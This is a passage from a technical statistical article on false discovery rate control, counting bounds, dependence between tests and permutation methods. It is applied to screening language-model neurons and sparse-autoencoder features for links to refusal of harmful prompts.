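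So "false entries outnumber missed effects" happens in at most 5% of studies. This is a weak promise when many effects are missed, as two screens of 10,000 features show. Each has 1,000 real effects, with a mean score of 1 in one screen and 5 in the other. The table gives typical results for independent two-sided tests, with π0 = 1 and γ = 0.05:

| Mean score of real effects | Rule | Listed | False | Missed below 0.05 |
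|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L smallest p-values | 84 | 47 | 133 |
| 1 | BH at 5% | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| 5 | L smallest p-values | 913 | 2 | 88 |
| 5 | BH at 5% | 1,032 | 46 | 13 |

With weak effects, more than half of the entries on the L list are false, but its guarantee holds because the 47 false entries are fewer than the 133 effects it misses. BH at about q = 63% would have produced much the same list. With strong effects, BH keeps its FDR below 5% but breaks the L list's guarantee, because its 46 false entries outnumber the 13 effects it misses. De Uña-Álvarez notes that neither guarantee implies the other. They agree when the screen contains no real effects, since each rule then produces a non-empty list in at most 5% of studies.

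The 84 is therefore much more useful as a count than as a list, since a researcher who ablated the top 84 features would ablate 47 of them for no reason. A list with many false entries can still be useful for building a classifier. According to Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, when the useful features are rare and weak, the best classifier keeps so many candidates that most are useless, and for the weakest effects the ideal FDR is close to 100%. A probe for harmful prompts might benefit from such a list.

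### Scanning all cut-offs

The best cut-off depends on what the effects look like. These are typical values of L with π0 = 1 in two screens of 10,000 features:

| Cut-off γ | L with 1,000 effects of mean score 1 | L with 40 effects of mean score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 84 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 134 | 0 |

Trying all four and reporting the largest would break the 95% guarantee, because each cut-off gives chance another opportunity. Meinshausen and Rice solve this with a margin wide enough to hold at every cut-off at once. Their recommended bound on the total number of real effects is

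L = max over t of [(count of p ≤ t) − mt − c·√(mt(1 − t))] / (1 − t).

The multiplier c is large enough that, in a screen without real effects, the count exceeds mt by at most the margin at all cut-offs t simultaneously with probability 1 − α. Suppose the screen has m₁ real effects and m₀ null units. The count at t is at most m₁ plus the number of null p-values below t. If that number is at most m₀t plus the margin, the count is at most m₁ + m₀t + margin. Subtracting mt and the margin leaves at most m₁ − m₁t = m₁(1 − t), and dividing by 1 − t gives at most m₁. This holds for every t, so it holds for the maximum over t. The division by 1 − t is needed because subtracting mt counts the m₁ real units as null.

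Scanning roughly doubles the margin: in Donoho and Jin's simulations, c for 95% confidence is 3.22 with 5,000 tests and 3.26 with 25,000, compared with 1.645 for a single cut-off. These figures leave out cut-offs below 1/m. Meinshausen and Rice advise against including those cut-offs, which raises c to about 4.7 because the smallest p-value fluctuates so much. With c = 3.24, the scanning bound is about 90 in the screen with 1,000 weak effects and about 30 in the screen with 40 strong ones. A researcher who guessed the best cut-off in the table would have got bounds of 134 and 33 respectively, but a wrong guess could have given zero.

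The bound also depends on the shape of the margin. Meinshausen and Rice analyse a margin proportional to t, which for 95% confidence counts only the p-values in excess of 20 times what chance would give. They prove that this version is zero exactly when BH at 5% rejects nothing, so it shares the main weakness of the Simes-based bounds. A constant margin subtracts about 136 from the excess count among 10,000 p-values, so the bound would miss the 40 strong effects completely. The margin proportional to the standard deviation does best overall in their asymptotic analysis.

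If the effects are weak, the bound will stay below the true number however many units are screened. A two-sided test of an effect with mean score 1 produces p-values near 1 about 61% as often as a test of a null unit does. Without assumptions about the distribution of effects, nobody can rule out that those p-values came from null units. By Meinshausen and Rice's formula for this case, such a bound can approach at most 393 of every 1,000 real effects.

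### A set of units fixed in advance

A researcher may care about one set of units chosen before the screen, such as all the features in one layer. Preusse, Vesely and Dickhaus (2023), in *Confidence bounds for the true discovery proportion*, derive a bound for this case from the exact distribution of the number of rejections. They assume independent tests and a known distribution for the p-values of real effects. The steps are:

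1. choose a step-up rule, meaning one that compares the sorted p-values with rising thresholds as BH does, and let R be the number of units it rejects;
2. for each possible number k of real effects, from zero to the size of the set, calculate the distribution of R and find the largest factor f ≤ 1 for which k ≥ f·R with probability at least 1 − α;
3. take the smallest of these factors;
4. apply the rule to the data, multiply the number of rejections by the factor and round up.

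The bound is valid because the smallest factor works for every k, including the true k. Researchers can calculate this factor before collecting any data.

With weak effects, the factor can be 1, so the bound equals the full number of rejections, R. This bound can be correct even though some rejections are surely false, because "at least R effects are real" only requires that the false rejections do not outnumber the real effects the rule missed, and the rule misses many weak effects. Missed effects offset false rejections in the same way in de Uña-Álvarez's list. The bound can fail if the effects are stronger than the researcher assumed, because the rule then misses fewer of them and there may be too few to offset the false rejections. Preusse and colleagues find this failure in their simulations. Assuming effects that are too strong is safe when the tests are independent.

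Step 2 includes the case of zero real effects, k = 0. If the rule rejects anything in more than a fraction α of pure-noise screens, the factor for that case is zero, and so is the bound. When the rule is BH, its level can therefore be at most α, and the bound is zero whenever BH at level α rejects nothing. Preusse and colleagues also allow thresholds of other shapes, which can reject when BH does not. When screening neurons, the harder requirement is knowing how strong the real effects are before finding any.

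### Why effects can be easier to count than to locate

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) models rare, weak effects using m independent test scores with standard deviation 1. A small share m^(−β) of the scores have mean μ = √(2r·log m), and the rest have mean 0. A larger β makes the effects rarer, and a larger r makes them stronger.

If 1,000 of a million neurons have real effects, with a mean score of 2, then about 159 of them will score above 3. About 1,350 null neurons will also score above 3 by chance, and the standard deviation of that count is 37. The 159 extra neurons are therefore an excess of more than four standard deviations, which is strong evidence that some effects are real. But only about one in ten of the 1,500 neurons above 3 is real, and their scores do little to show which. A stricter cut-off removes real effects as well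 as null neurons. Because null neurons are so much more common, a neuron has to score about 4.45 before it is more likely to be real than null, and only about 7 of the 1,000 real effects score that high.

The same reasoning gives the strength μ at which it becomes possible to locate real effects. With s real effects among m tests, the prior odds against a given test having a real effect are about m/s to 1. A score of x multiplies the odds in favour of a real effect by exp(μx − μ²/2). A typical real effect scores x = μ, so the factor is exp(μ²/2), which offsets the prior odds when μ = √(2·log(m/s)). For 100 real effects among 100,000 tests, this is √(2·log 1,000) ≈ 3.72.

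*Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (Abraham, Castillo and Roquain, 2021) proves that this is the boundary for every possible procedure. It measures error as the FDR plus the expected share of real effects missed. If μ is a fixed percentage above the boundary, the lowest achievable error tends to 0 as the number of tests grows. If μ is a fixed percentage below, no procedure does appreciably better than rejecting nothing, which has an error of 1. BH reaches the boundary if its level falls slowly as the number of tests grows, so replacing BH with another procedure would not lower the boundary.

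Detecting that some effects exist takes much less. Higher criticism computes Tukey's score for the count of small p-values at every cut-off, instead of only at 0.05, and takes the maximum. It is closely related to Meinshausen and Rice's recommended bound, which is positive exactly when higher criticism with a matching critical value rejects. Donoho and Jin prove that it succeeds whenever r exceeds a detection boundary, below which every test fails:

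- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) derives the same boundary by a different route and credits it to Yuri Ingster and then, independently, to Jin. With 100 effects among 100,000 tests, the share is 0.001 = 100,000^(−0.6), so β = 0.6 and the boundary is r = 0.1. The other goals have boundaries of their own:

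| Goal, for 100 real effects among 100,000 tests | Boundary | Mean score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that some effects are real | r = β − 1/2 = 0.10 | 1.52 |
| Get a non-empty list from BH | r = (1 − √(1 − β))² = 0.135 | 1.76 |
| Bring Meinshausen and Rice's bound close to the true number | r = 2β − 1 = 0.20 | 2.15 |
| Locate nearly all the effects with few false entries | r = β = 0.60 | 3.72 |

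The third row comes from *Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* (Cai, Jin and Low, 2007), which also shows how to do better. Its method compares the excess of high scores at two neighbouring cut-offs. From how quickly the excess shrinks, one can estimate the mean score of the real effects, and from that the share of them that lies beyond the cut-off. Dividing the visible excess by this share gives an estimate of the total. In Donoho and Jin's model this works down to the detection boundary, so in principle a researcher can estimate the number of effects whenever they can be detected. A version with a wider margin is a valid lower bound even if the effects differ in strength, as long as they all go in the same direction and the noise is normal.

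When fewer than about m^(1/4) of m tests have real effects (18 of 100,000, for example), higher criticism and BH have the same detection boundary. If refusal depended on a dozen features, counting small p-values would therefore have no asymptotic advantage over BH, even for detecting that such features exist.

### How far the boundaries apply to real screens

All these boundaries are asymptotic: they describe the limit as the number of tests goes to infinity, and 100,000 tests are too few for them to be accurate. With 100 effects at the detection boundary of 1.52, the expected excess of high scores is at most about 0.6 standard deviations at any cut-off. Higher criticism at the 5% level detects effects only when the excess is above about 3.3, so it would nearly always miss these. The expected excess reaches 3.3 only when the mean score is about 2.5. At that strength, BH at 5% also returns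 a non-empty list in roughly 60% of screens, so counting has little advantage left.

Donoho and Jin warn that the number of tests needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one calculation, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the expected excess is 1.6 standard deviations for a million tests and only 2.3 for ten billion. Convergence near the location boundary can be just as slow. *Lower bounds in multiple testing* (Rabinovich, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) covers every procedure that ranks the units and keeps the top ones, including BH and the list of the L smallest p-values. In one example, 10,000 tests include 100 real effects with a mean score of 3.3, somewhat above the location boundary of 3.03. By the paper's formula, the larger of the FDR and the share of missed effects falls no faster than m^(−0.004). At that rate, a million times as many tests would reduce it by about 6%. BH came close to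 the paper's theoretical limit at 10,000 tests.

Counting has a clearer advantage when the effects are numerous. Multiplying both the number of tests and the number of real effects by ten does not move the location boundary, which depends only on the ratio m/s, but it multiplies the excess of high scores, measured in standard deviations, by √10. With a mean score of 2, the excess is about 1.4 standard deviations in a screen with 100 effects among 100,000 tests, and 4.4 in one with 1,000 among a million. In the larger screen, higher criticism usually detects the effects, while BH at 5% returns an empty list more than half the time. Even there, Meinshausen and Rice's lower bound on the number of real effects would be only around 40 out of the 1,000.

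There is no matching upper bound on the number of units with an effect. A unit with a tiny effect looks just like a null unit, so, as Cai and colleagues point out, we can never rule out that every unit in the screen has some effect. A lower bound of 3 therefore cannot confirm that refusal depends on only a handful of features, although a lower bound of 84 can refute it.

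## How correlated neurons affect each guarantee

The bound of 84 real effects among 10,000 features holds only if the tests are independent, and tests in a neuron screen are correlated. BH usually keeps its average error rate despite the correlation, but it occasionally returns a long list of findings that are almost all false. A counting bound that assumes independence can be wrong far more often than its stated 5%. Shuffling the prompt labels makes the bound valid again, but often much lower.

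### How correlated neurons and features are

A screen computes every test score from the same prompts. If the prompts are independent of each other and two neurons' activations have correlation r within both the harmful and the benign prompts, the neurons' test scores also have correlation r, however many prompts there are. Kluger and Owen note the same equality for genes measured on the same people. Adding prompts therefore makes effects easier to detect but does not change the dependence between tests.

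Some neurons are close to duplicates. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of neurons in the same layer whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They found 907,352 such pairs in the small language model Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B, which has a similar design. They examined three layers of each model, or roughly 30,000 neurons, so each neuron had on average about 59 such partners in Phi-2 and 1.3 in Llama-2-7B.

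Neurons with similar functions also tend to have correlated activity. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) estimated how many independent directions the activity of neurons that specialise in rare words spans, as a share of the number of neurons. The share was 0.72 to 0.81 for these neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for randomly chosen ones, and a lower share indicates more correlation. Information is also repeated across layers. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) found that one component common to the layers in the upper half of the language model OLMo-2 had a normalised weight of 0.65, compared with 0.17 for the next component. A screen that covers every layer therefore tests much of the same information many times.

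Features from sparse autoencoders look much less correlated than neurons. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an autoencoder with 20,480 features on GPT-2 large and computed how strongly the firing of each feature correlated with that of every other feature across tokens. Over all 209 million pairs, the average absolute correlation was about 0.002. That figure comes from ordinary web text, though, and prompts about weapons or fraud could easily activate many related features together.

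Autoencoders can also split one general feature into several specialised ones, which suggests that some features are near-duplicates. According to *C²R* (2026), redundant features usually have similar decoder directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two autoencoders of different sizes and found that, among pairs of features with fairly similar directions, this similarity explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the features activate. But Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. In their idealised model of a split, only one of the specialised features is active at a time. Researchers should therefore measure activations on the screen's own prompts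 to find out how dependent the tests are.

Splitting also makes effects weaker. A feature that fires on 20% of 200 harmful prompts and 10% of 200 benign ones has a test score of about 2.8. If a larger autoencoder splits it into two fragments, each firing on a different half of those prompts, each fragment scores about 1.9. The screen now has two true findings instead of one, and both are harder to detect.

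### What BH needs, and what two-sided tests do to it

In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli extended BH's guarantee from independent tests to tests with positive regression dependency (PRDS). Call a set of score vectors "increasing" if raising any of the scores never takes a vector out of the set. PRDS requires that, for every increasing set D and every null unit i,

P(all the scores together fall in D, given that unit i scores x)

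never falls as x rises. In other words, a higher score for a null unit must never make high scores elsewhere less likely. For one-sided tests with normal scores, this holds if no null unit has a negative correlation with any other unit. Neurons can easily break that condition.

Two-sided tests violate the positive-dependence condition even when all correlations are positive. Both very high and very low scores count as evidence, so a smaller p-value for one neuron can make a small p-value for another less likely. Suppose neuron A is null, neuron B has a real effect with a mean score of 3, and their scores have correlation 0.8. If A scores 0, B has a p-value below 0.05 with probability 96%. If A scores 2 or −2, A's p-value is much smaller. B's expected score is 4.6 when A scores 2 and 1.4 when A scores −2, and the probability that B's p-value is below 0.05 falls to 59% on average.

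Without PRDS the standard proof doesn't apply, but BH may still control the FDR. Kluger and Owen cite simulation studies in which BH kept the FDR below its target under more general dependence. *Some Results on the Control of the False Discovery Rate under Dependence* (Farcomeni, 2007) shows that some degree of dependence is harmless. For two-sided normal scores and a screen with no real effects, Wei's result about the Simes test caps the FDR at 2.72 times q.

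The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction controls the FDR under any dependence between tests by running BH at level q divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, a sum of about ln m + 0.58. If the interval from 0 to q is divided into m steps of width q/m, a null p-value lands in each step with probability q/m. When BH at the uncorrected level q lists a null unit whose p-value is in the k-th step, the list must have at least k entries, so that unit adds at most 1/k to the FDP. Adding up over all steps and all units gives an FDR of at most q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), however the tests are related. Dividing q by the sum therefore lowers this bound to q.

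The divisor is about 11 for 32,000 features and 14.4 for a million neurons, so to guarantee an FDR of 10% in the larger screen, the researcher has to run BH at 0.7%. The number of prompts needed grows by a much smaller factor than the divisor. For a list of 400 out of 32,000 features, the required score rises from about 3.2 to 3.9, which takes about 43% more prompts. The correction also guards against a contrived worst case, in which the list is as short as a null unit's p-value allows whenever that unit makes the list. Few people would expect a language model to produce this pattern. Even with the correction, BH limits only the average FDP.

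### Occasional lists full of false findings

Kluger and Owen study how far the FDP can differ from that average. They ran 25,000 simulations under each of four kinds of dependence, with 22,283 one-sided tests and BH at q = 10%. About a tenth of the tests had real effects, with a mean score of 2. The first kind took its correlations from a model of gene activity in 37 people, with three factors that influence genes across the whole screen. The second divided those correlations by ten. The other two used blocks of 100 tests, correlated at 0.5 or 0.05 within a block and independent between blocks.

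The average FDP stayed below 10% in all four settings. When the correlations were confined to blocks, even strong ones, the FDP of each simulated study was typically close to that average. With the full gene correlations, the FDP had a long tail, and a researcher would occasionally get a list made up mostly of false entries. Dividing the correlations by ten removed the worst cases. Kluger and Owen conclude that the danger comes from strong correlations across the whole screen. Small clusters of near-duplicates, such as copies of one autoencoder feature, matter much less because their errors average out over many clusters.

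A simple case shows how the long tail arises. Suppose 32,000 features have hardly any real effects, and all their scores have correlation 0.3 with one another. Each score is then the sum of two parts:

score = √0.3 × W + √0.7 × (the feature's own noise),

where W is a standard normal number that all features share. In about 98% of studies, W is below 2.1 and BH with q = 10% lists few features or none. If W is 2.5, every null score shifts up by about 1.4, and BH lists some 7,000 features, nearly all false. A value of 2.5 or more comes up about once in 160 studies. In Kluger and Owen's gene model, too, the shared factors settled nearly everything: the FDP varied about 325 times as much between draws of the factors as within one draw.

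In a neuron screen, W could be an accidental imbalance between the two samples of prompts. If the harmful sample contains more questions than the benign one, every neuron that responds to questions shifts at once. Kluger and Owen prove that bursts become especially severe when real effects are rare. If the number of real effects grows more slowly than the square root of the number of tests, the FDP can approach 100% while the list still includes a fixed share of all the neurons tested. For a million neurons the square root is 1,000, so a search for a few hundred refusal neurons roughly fits this condition.

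One remedy is to estimate the shared factors and remove them before testing. *Control of the False Discovery Rate Under Arbitrary Covariance Dependence* (Han, Gu and Fan, 2010) proposes such a method, which subtracts the principal factors and leaves much weaker correlations. In interpretability, though, a factor may itself reflect the behaviour of interest. If refusal shifts thousands of neurons along one common direction, a careless adjustment would subtract the effect along with the noise.

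### Counting bounds break under much weaker correlation

Dependence does not change how many small p-values chance produces on average, but it widens the spread, so a counting bound needs a larger margin. For each test, define an indicator that is 1 if the p-value falls below the cut-off γ and 0 otherwise. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of indicators and no unit has an effect, then

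variance of the chance count = mγ(1 − γ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Even tiny correlations matter because ρ is multiplied by m − 1. In the screen of 10,000 features with 620 p-values below 0.05, ρ = 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 101. The standard deviation rises from 22 to 219, and the margin rises from 36 to 360. Since the excess over chance is only 120, the bound falls from 84 to zero.

The table shows the same calculation for other patterns of dependence. In the rows for the two language models, the number of close partners per neuron comes from Singh and Sajjad's counts. Each neuron is assumed to have a correlation of exactly 0.8 with each close partner, and all weaker correlations are ignored.

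| Dependence among 10,000 two-sided tests | Standard deviation of chance count | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 36 | 84 |
| Close pairs as in Llama-2-7B | 27 | 44 | 76 |
| Blocks of 100, scores correlated at 0.5 | 85 | 139 | 0 |
| Close pairs as in Phi-2 | 109 | 179 | 0 |
| All indicators correlated at 0.01 | 219 | 360 | 0 |

BH behaved well in Kluger and Owen's simulations with correlated blocks of 100, but the same pattern makes this counting bound uninformative. The bound depends on a small excess over a large expected count, and a little extra noise can hide that excess.

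For normal scores with correlation r, the indicators of two-sided tests at 0.05 have a correlation of about 0.55r². A typical r of 0.13, positive or negative, therefore gives ρ of about 0.01, and in a screen of a million neurons, a typical r of only 0.0013 doubles the variance. Because r is squared, negative correlations do not cancel positive ones. With one-sided tests, the indicator correlation is about 0.22r for small r, so opposite signs can partly cancel. This is a reason to prefer one-sided tests when the direction of the effect is known in advance.

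The independence formula would still give 84 in every row of the table. At ρ = 0.01, it would produce a positive bound in about 26% of screens with no real effects if a single shared factor causes the dependence, and in about 43% if the chance count is roughly normal. The nominal rate is 5%.

### Shuffling the prompt labels

Estimating ρ accurately enough for this correction is hard, but a researcher can avoid the problem by letting the data generate the chance count. Each prompt comes with a list of activations, one per neuron, and a label, harmful or benign. Shuffling the labels breaks any link between label and activation. It leaves each prompt's activations together, so the correlations between neurons survive. For one cut-off γ, chosen in advance, the procedure is:

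1. compute all p-values with the true labels, and count those at or below γ;
2. shuffle the labels among the prompts, recompute every p-value and count again;
3. repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and include the true labelling as one of the repetitions;
4. take the 95% quantile of these counts as a ceiling on the number of false findings;
5. subtract the ceiling from the count in step 1.

This works because the labels carry no information about the null units' activations, so the number of null p-values below γ under the true labels behaves like a random draw from the numbers under shuffled labels. It exceeds the 95% quantile of those shuffled numbers in at most 5% of studies. Because the researcher doesn't know which units are null, they have to count all units after each shuffle, which can only raise the quantile used as the ceiling.

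The shuffles need no further model runs, because the researcher has already saved the activations. The number of shuffles also doesn't have to grow with the number of neurons. Vesely, Finos and Goeman (2021), in *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests*, consider 200 shuffles generally sufficient at the 5% level.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2005), in *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses for multiple testing*, extend the idea to all cut-offs at once. They take the same quantile of the shuffled counts at each cut-off, which gives a curve. They lower the quantile step by step from its highest value, for as long as fewer than 5% of the shuffles exceed the curve at one or more cut-offs. The lower bound on the number of true findings is the largest amount by which the count in the unshuffled data exceeds this curve.

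They evaluated the method on 1,000 simulated tests with 30 observations in each group. Each real effect shifted its group average by one standard deviation. In the dependent version, neighbouring tests had correlations of up to 0.9, but about 90% of all correlations were below 0.01. The table gives results at 95% confidence, averaged over 100 simulations, with Storey's estimate of the number of real effects for comparison.

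| Real effects | Tests | Shuffling bound | Findings named with family-wise control | Storey's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dependent | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 100 | independent | 85 | 45 | 99 |
| 100 | dependent | 72 | 46 | 152 |
| 500 | dependent | 428 | 229 | 510 |

Family-wise control limits the chance of even one false finding. In simulations with dependent tests and no real effects, the shuffling bound was above zero 3% of the time and Storey's estimate 48% of the time. With 100 real effects, Storey's estimate had a standard deviation of 169, compared with 10 for the bound. However, these effects were not weak, with a typical score of nearly 4 each.

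A study of breast cancer patients is closer to the case of many weak effects. At 95% confidence, family-wise control identified three genes, out of 5,408, whose activity differed with disease outcome. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's lower bound on the number of such genes, at the same confidence, was 355. At 99% confidence, family-wise control identified none and the bound was 126. Meinshausen and Bühlmann did not run BH on these data, but it would normally list more genes than a family-wise method.

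Shuffling cannot recover information lost to dependence. In the screen with ρ = 0.01, the shuffled counts would have a standard deviation of about 219, so the bound would be zero. If the 620 small p-values came from a screen with 1,000 real effects of mean score 1, the researcher would need about three times as many prompts before the typical excess was larger than the margin. With that many prompts, the mean score would be about 1.7, and BH at 5% would typically list around ten features. At this level of dependence, the valid count becomes informative only once BH has also started to list features.

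### Choosing the cut-off afterwards

A researcher may want to know how many of the top 100 or top 500 findings are real without choosing a cut-off in advance. *False Discovery Control for Multiple Tests of Association Under General Dependence* (Meinshausen, 2006) uses shuffled labels to bound the number of false findings at every cut-off simultaneously. Meinshausen's R package *howmany* computes corresponding lower bounds on the number of true findings.

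*Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, Solari and Goeman, 2018) closes a gap in the proof of Meinshausen's method. Meinshausen built the candidate curves for the ceiling from the data, including p-values of units with real effects, so the choice of curve could behave differently under true and shuffled labels. Hemerik and colleagues instead fix a family of curves that never cross before seeing the data. Their method picks the lowest curve that, for at least 95% of the shuffles, lies above the counts at every cut-off of interest. They also describe an iterative version that lowers the ceiling further by using the real effects established in the first pass.

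They compared several versions on data from 295 cancer patients, testing 4,928 genes for a link with survival free of metastasis. There were 449 p-values below 0.001 and 957 below 0.01. The entries are upper bounds on the false share, at 90% confidence:

| Method | Cut-off 0.001 | Cut-off 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed testing with the Simes test | 9.6% | 40.9% |
| Closed testing valid under any dependence | 55.2% | 79.0% |
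| Shuffling, curves from the beta distribution | 7.6% | 12.5% |
| Shuffling, Simes-shaped curves, cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.01 | 3.8% | 18.6% |
| Shuffling, Simes-shaped curves, all cut-offs | 14.3% | 51.2% |

At a cut-off of 0.01, the third method guarantees at least 837 real effects, compared with 566 for the Simes-based bound. Part of the gain comes from learning the dependence from the data instead of allowing for a bad case. The rest comes from covering fewer cut-offs. When the Simes-shaped curves have to hold at every cut-off, shuffling does worse than ordinary closed testing. The shape of the curves also matters a lot, and a researcher who chose it after seeing the results would lose the guarantee. Nearly a fifth of these genes had p-values below 0.01, so we can learn little from this comparison about screens in which BH finds nothing.

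### Adding up diffuse evidence

Vesely and colleagues use sums instead of the Simes test in closed testing to detect weak evidence spread across many units. For any set of units, they add up the test scores, or a function of them such as the logarithm of the p-value, and compare the total with the totals they get after shuffling the labels.

In a small example from Vesely and colleagues, two units have scores of 6 and 5, for a total of 11. Five shuffles give totals of 3, 11, 9, 6 and 7. At a very lenient level of 40%, the critical value is 9, the fourth smallest of the six totals including the observed one. The observed total exceeds it, so the test rejects the claim that neither unit has an effect. Closed testing converts such rejections into lower bounds as before, and Vesely and colleagues provide a shortcut whose running time grows only a little faster than the number of units. Further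 iterations tighten the bounds, which remain valid if the researcher stops early.

In the screen with 1,000 weak effects among 10,000 features, the expected total of the squared scores is about 11,000, compared with 10,000 if no feature had an effect. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation is 141, so the excess is about seven standard deviations. Removing the features with the largest scores until the remaining total is no longer significant gives a lower bound on the number of true effects. The bound is the number of features removed, about 87 here. Counting small p-values gave 84, and the Simes-based bound is usually zero in this screen.

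Correlation between neurons affects a sum as much as it affects a count. With the correlations that reduced the counting bound to zero, the standard deviation of the sum rises to about 1,900, so an excess of 1,000 could easily arise by chance. Sums from shuffled data would have the same spread, so the test would remain valid but would rarely reject the null hypothesis.

### When shuffling is legitimate

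All these methods need exchangeability, which means the joint distribution of the null units' p-values must stay the same under every shuffle of the labels. This is stronger than requiring each null neuron to behave the same on harmful and benign prompts. Suppose two neurons each have the same distribution of activations under both labels, but are correlated on harmful prompts and independent on benign ones. By Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition, at most one of them counts as null. Their bound can therefore include neurons that change only in how they relate to others, which a researcher looking for refusal neurons may not want to count.

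Labels have to be shuffled between units that the researcher sampled independently. Tokens within one prompt depend on each other, so the researcher has to shuffle the labels of whole prompts. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly treat documents, not tokens, as the independent unit when they compute confidence intervals for comparing autoencoders.

Prompts from a shared template are not independent either. Suppose each class has 10 templates of its own, with 20 topics inserted into each, and a null neuron's activations on two prompts from the same template have correlation 0.3. The average over these 200 prompts has 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times the variance of an average over 200 independent ones. An ordinary t-test assumes independence, so about 45% of null neurons get p-values below 0.05. Shuffling individual prompts breaks up the templates, so only about 5% of neurons have p-values below 0.05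 after a shuffle. The bound then counts the difference, close to 40% of all neurons, as real effects. BH also fails, because it uses the same faulty p-values.

The researcher can instead shuffle the labels of whole templates. With twenty templates, there are 184,756 ways to label ten of them harmful, which is enough. With three templates per class, there are only 20 ways. Reversing every label gives the same two-sided p-values, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, and the bound can never be positive at 95% confidence. A better design uses each template in both classes, once with a harmful topic and once with a benign one, and swaps labels only within these pairs.

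If harmful prompts are more varied than benign ones, a neuron can have the same average activation on both but a different spread. Vesely and colleagues mention this situation, known as the Behrens–Fisher problem, as one where exchangeability fails even in very large samples. For differences in averages, equal sample sizes largely solve this problem. Let Σₕ and Σᵦ be the covariances of the activations on the nₕ harmful and nᵦ benign prompts. The differences in averages have covariance Σₕ/nₕ + Σᵦ/nᵦ, whereas shuffling the labels produces about Σₕ/nᵦ + Σᵦ/nₕ. The two agree when nₕ = nᵦ.

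Taking the harmful prompts from one dataset and the benign prompts from another causes a more serious problem. Neurons that respond to any difference between the datasets, such as length or style, then count as true findings, and shuffling labels across the datasets does not remove them. If several datasets each contain both kinds of prompt, the researcher can shuffle labels within each dataset so that neurons responding only to differences between datasets are not counted. If each dataset contains only one kind, no valid shuffle can separate the effect of harmfulness from that of the prompts' source.

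## Choosing a subset after the screen

Most researchers use only part of the BH list. They keep the top 50 entries, drop the small effects, look at a single layer, or leave out findings they already knew about. FDR control covers the full list and does not carry over to the part they keep.

Suppose BH lists 1,000 features, 50 of which are false discoveries. A researcher sets aside the 900 with an obvious connection to harmful prompts, such as those that respond to weapons, and studies the 100 surprising ones. False discoveries usually have no such connection, so all 50 may be among the 100. Half of the features the researcher studies would then be false discoveries, compared with 5% of the original list.

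Geneticists often discard significant genes whose estimated effect is small, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* warns that this can also compromise FDR control. In a neuron screen, a null neuron with highly variable activations can show a large difference between harmful and benign prompts by chance, so a filter that keeps large differences may favour such neurons. Keeping only the smallest p-values is safer, because false findings tend to have the larger p-values on the list. The guarantee may still fail if the researcher chooses how many to keep after seeing the results.

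### Strong findings let doubtful ones in

Adding tests can also produce false findings among the original features. If 1,000 features from an early layer have no real effect and their tests are independent, BH at 10% on these features alone returns an empty list nine times out of ten. Suppose 1,000 features from a late layer, all with overwhelming effects, are then added. The threshold at rank 1,000 is now 1,000 × 10%/2,000 = 0.05, and it settles at about 0.053 once some early features join the list. BH then falsely selects about 53 early features.

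The list now has 1,053 entries, of which 5% are false, well within the 10% limit. But the 53 features from the early layer are all false. Finner and Roters showed in 2001 how researchers can "cheat with FDR", intentionally or not. Researchers who screen every layer together can easily do this by accident. If the early layer matters on its own, the researcher should run BH on it separately.

### Building the filter into BH

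Some filters are simple enough to write down before the screen. For these, Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2020), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, propose Focused BH:

1. fix the filter before looking at the p-values;
2. for each p-value t in the screen, take all units with p-values up to t and apply the filter to them;
3. estimate the false share of what remains as m × t divided by the number of remaining units;
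4. find the largest t for which this estimate is at most q, and report the units that remain at that t.

BH uses the same estimate without the filter. The numerator stays the same because, at worst, the filter removes no false entries at all.

This example uses the ten p-values from the first section, again with q = 10%. The filter keeps only the strongest unit in each group of near-duplicates, and the unit at rank 4 is a near-duplicate of the one at rank 1.

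| Cut-off t | Units up to t | Left after the filter | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.012 | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.034 | 3 | 3 | 11.3% |
| 0.038 | 4 | 3 | 12.7% |
| 0.047 | 5 | 4 | 11.8% |

At higher cut-offs, the estimated false share is above 40%. Plain BH lists five units. The filter leaves four of them, and their estimated false share is above the target. Focused BH lowers the cut-off to 0.012 and reports two units.

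The method also works for a researcher who decides in advance to keep the top N units. It then finds the largest rank up to N whose p-value meets the BH threshold for that rank. With N = 3, it again reports two units, because the third unit's p-value is above its threshold of 0.03.

Katsevich and colleagues prove that Focused BH controls the FDR under positive regression dependency (PRDS) if the filter is monotonic. A filter is monotonic if lower p-values and a longer unfiltered list never make the filtered list shorter. Keeping the strongest unit of each group meets this condition, since further hits can only add groups. Discarding every group with more than five hits violates it, because a sixth hit removes the other five. If each null p-value is independent of all the others, the filter need not be monotonic, as long as its result depends only on which units are on the list. Katsevich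 and colleagues also give a more conservative version for arbitrary filters and arbitrary dependence.

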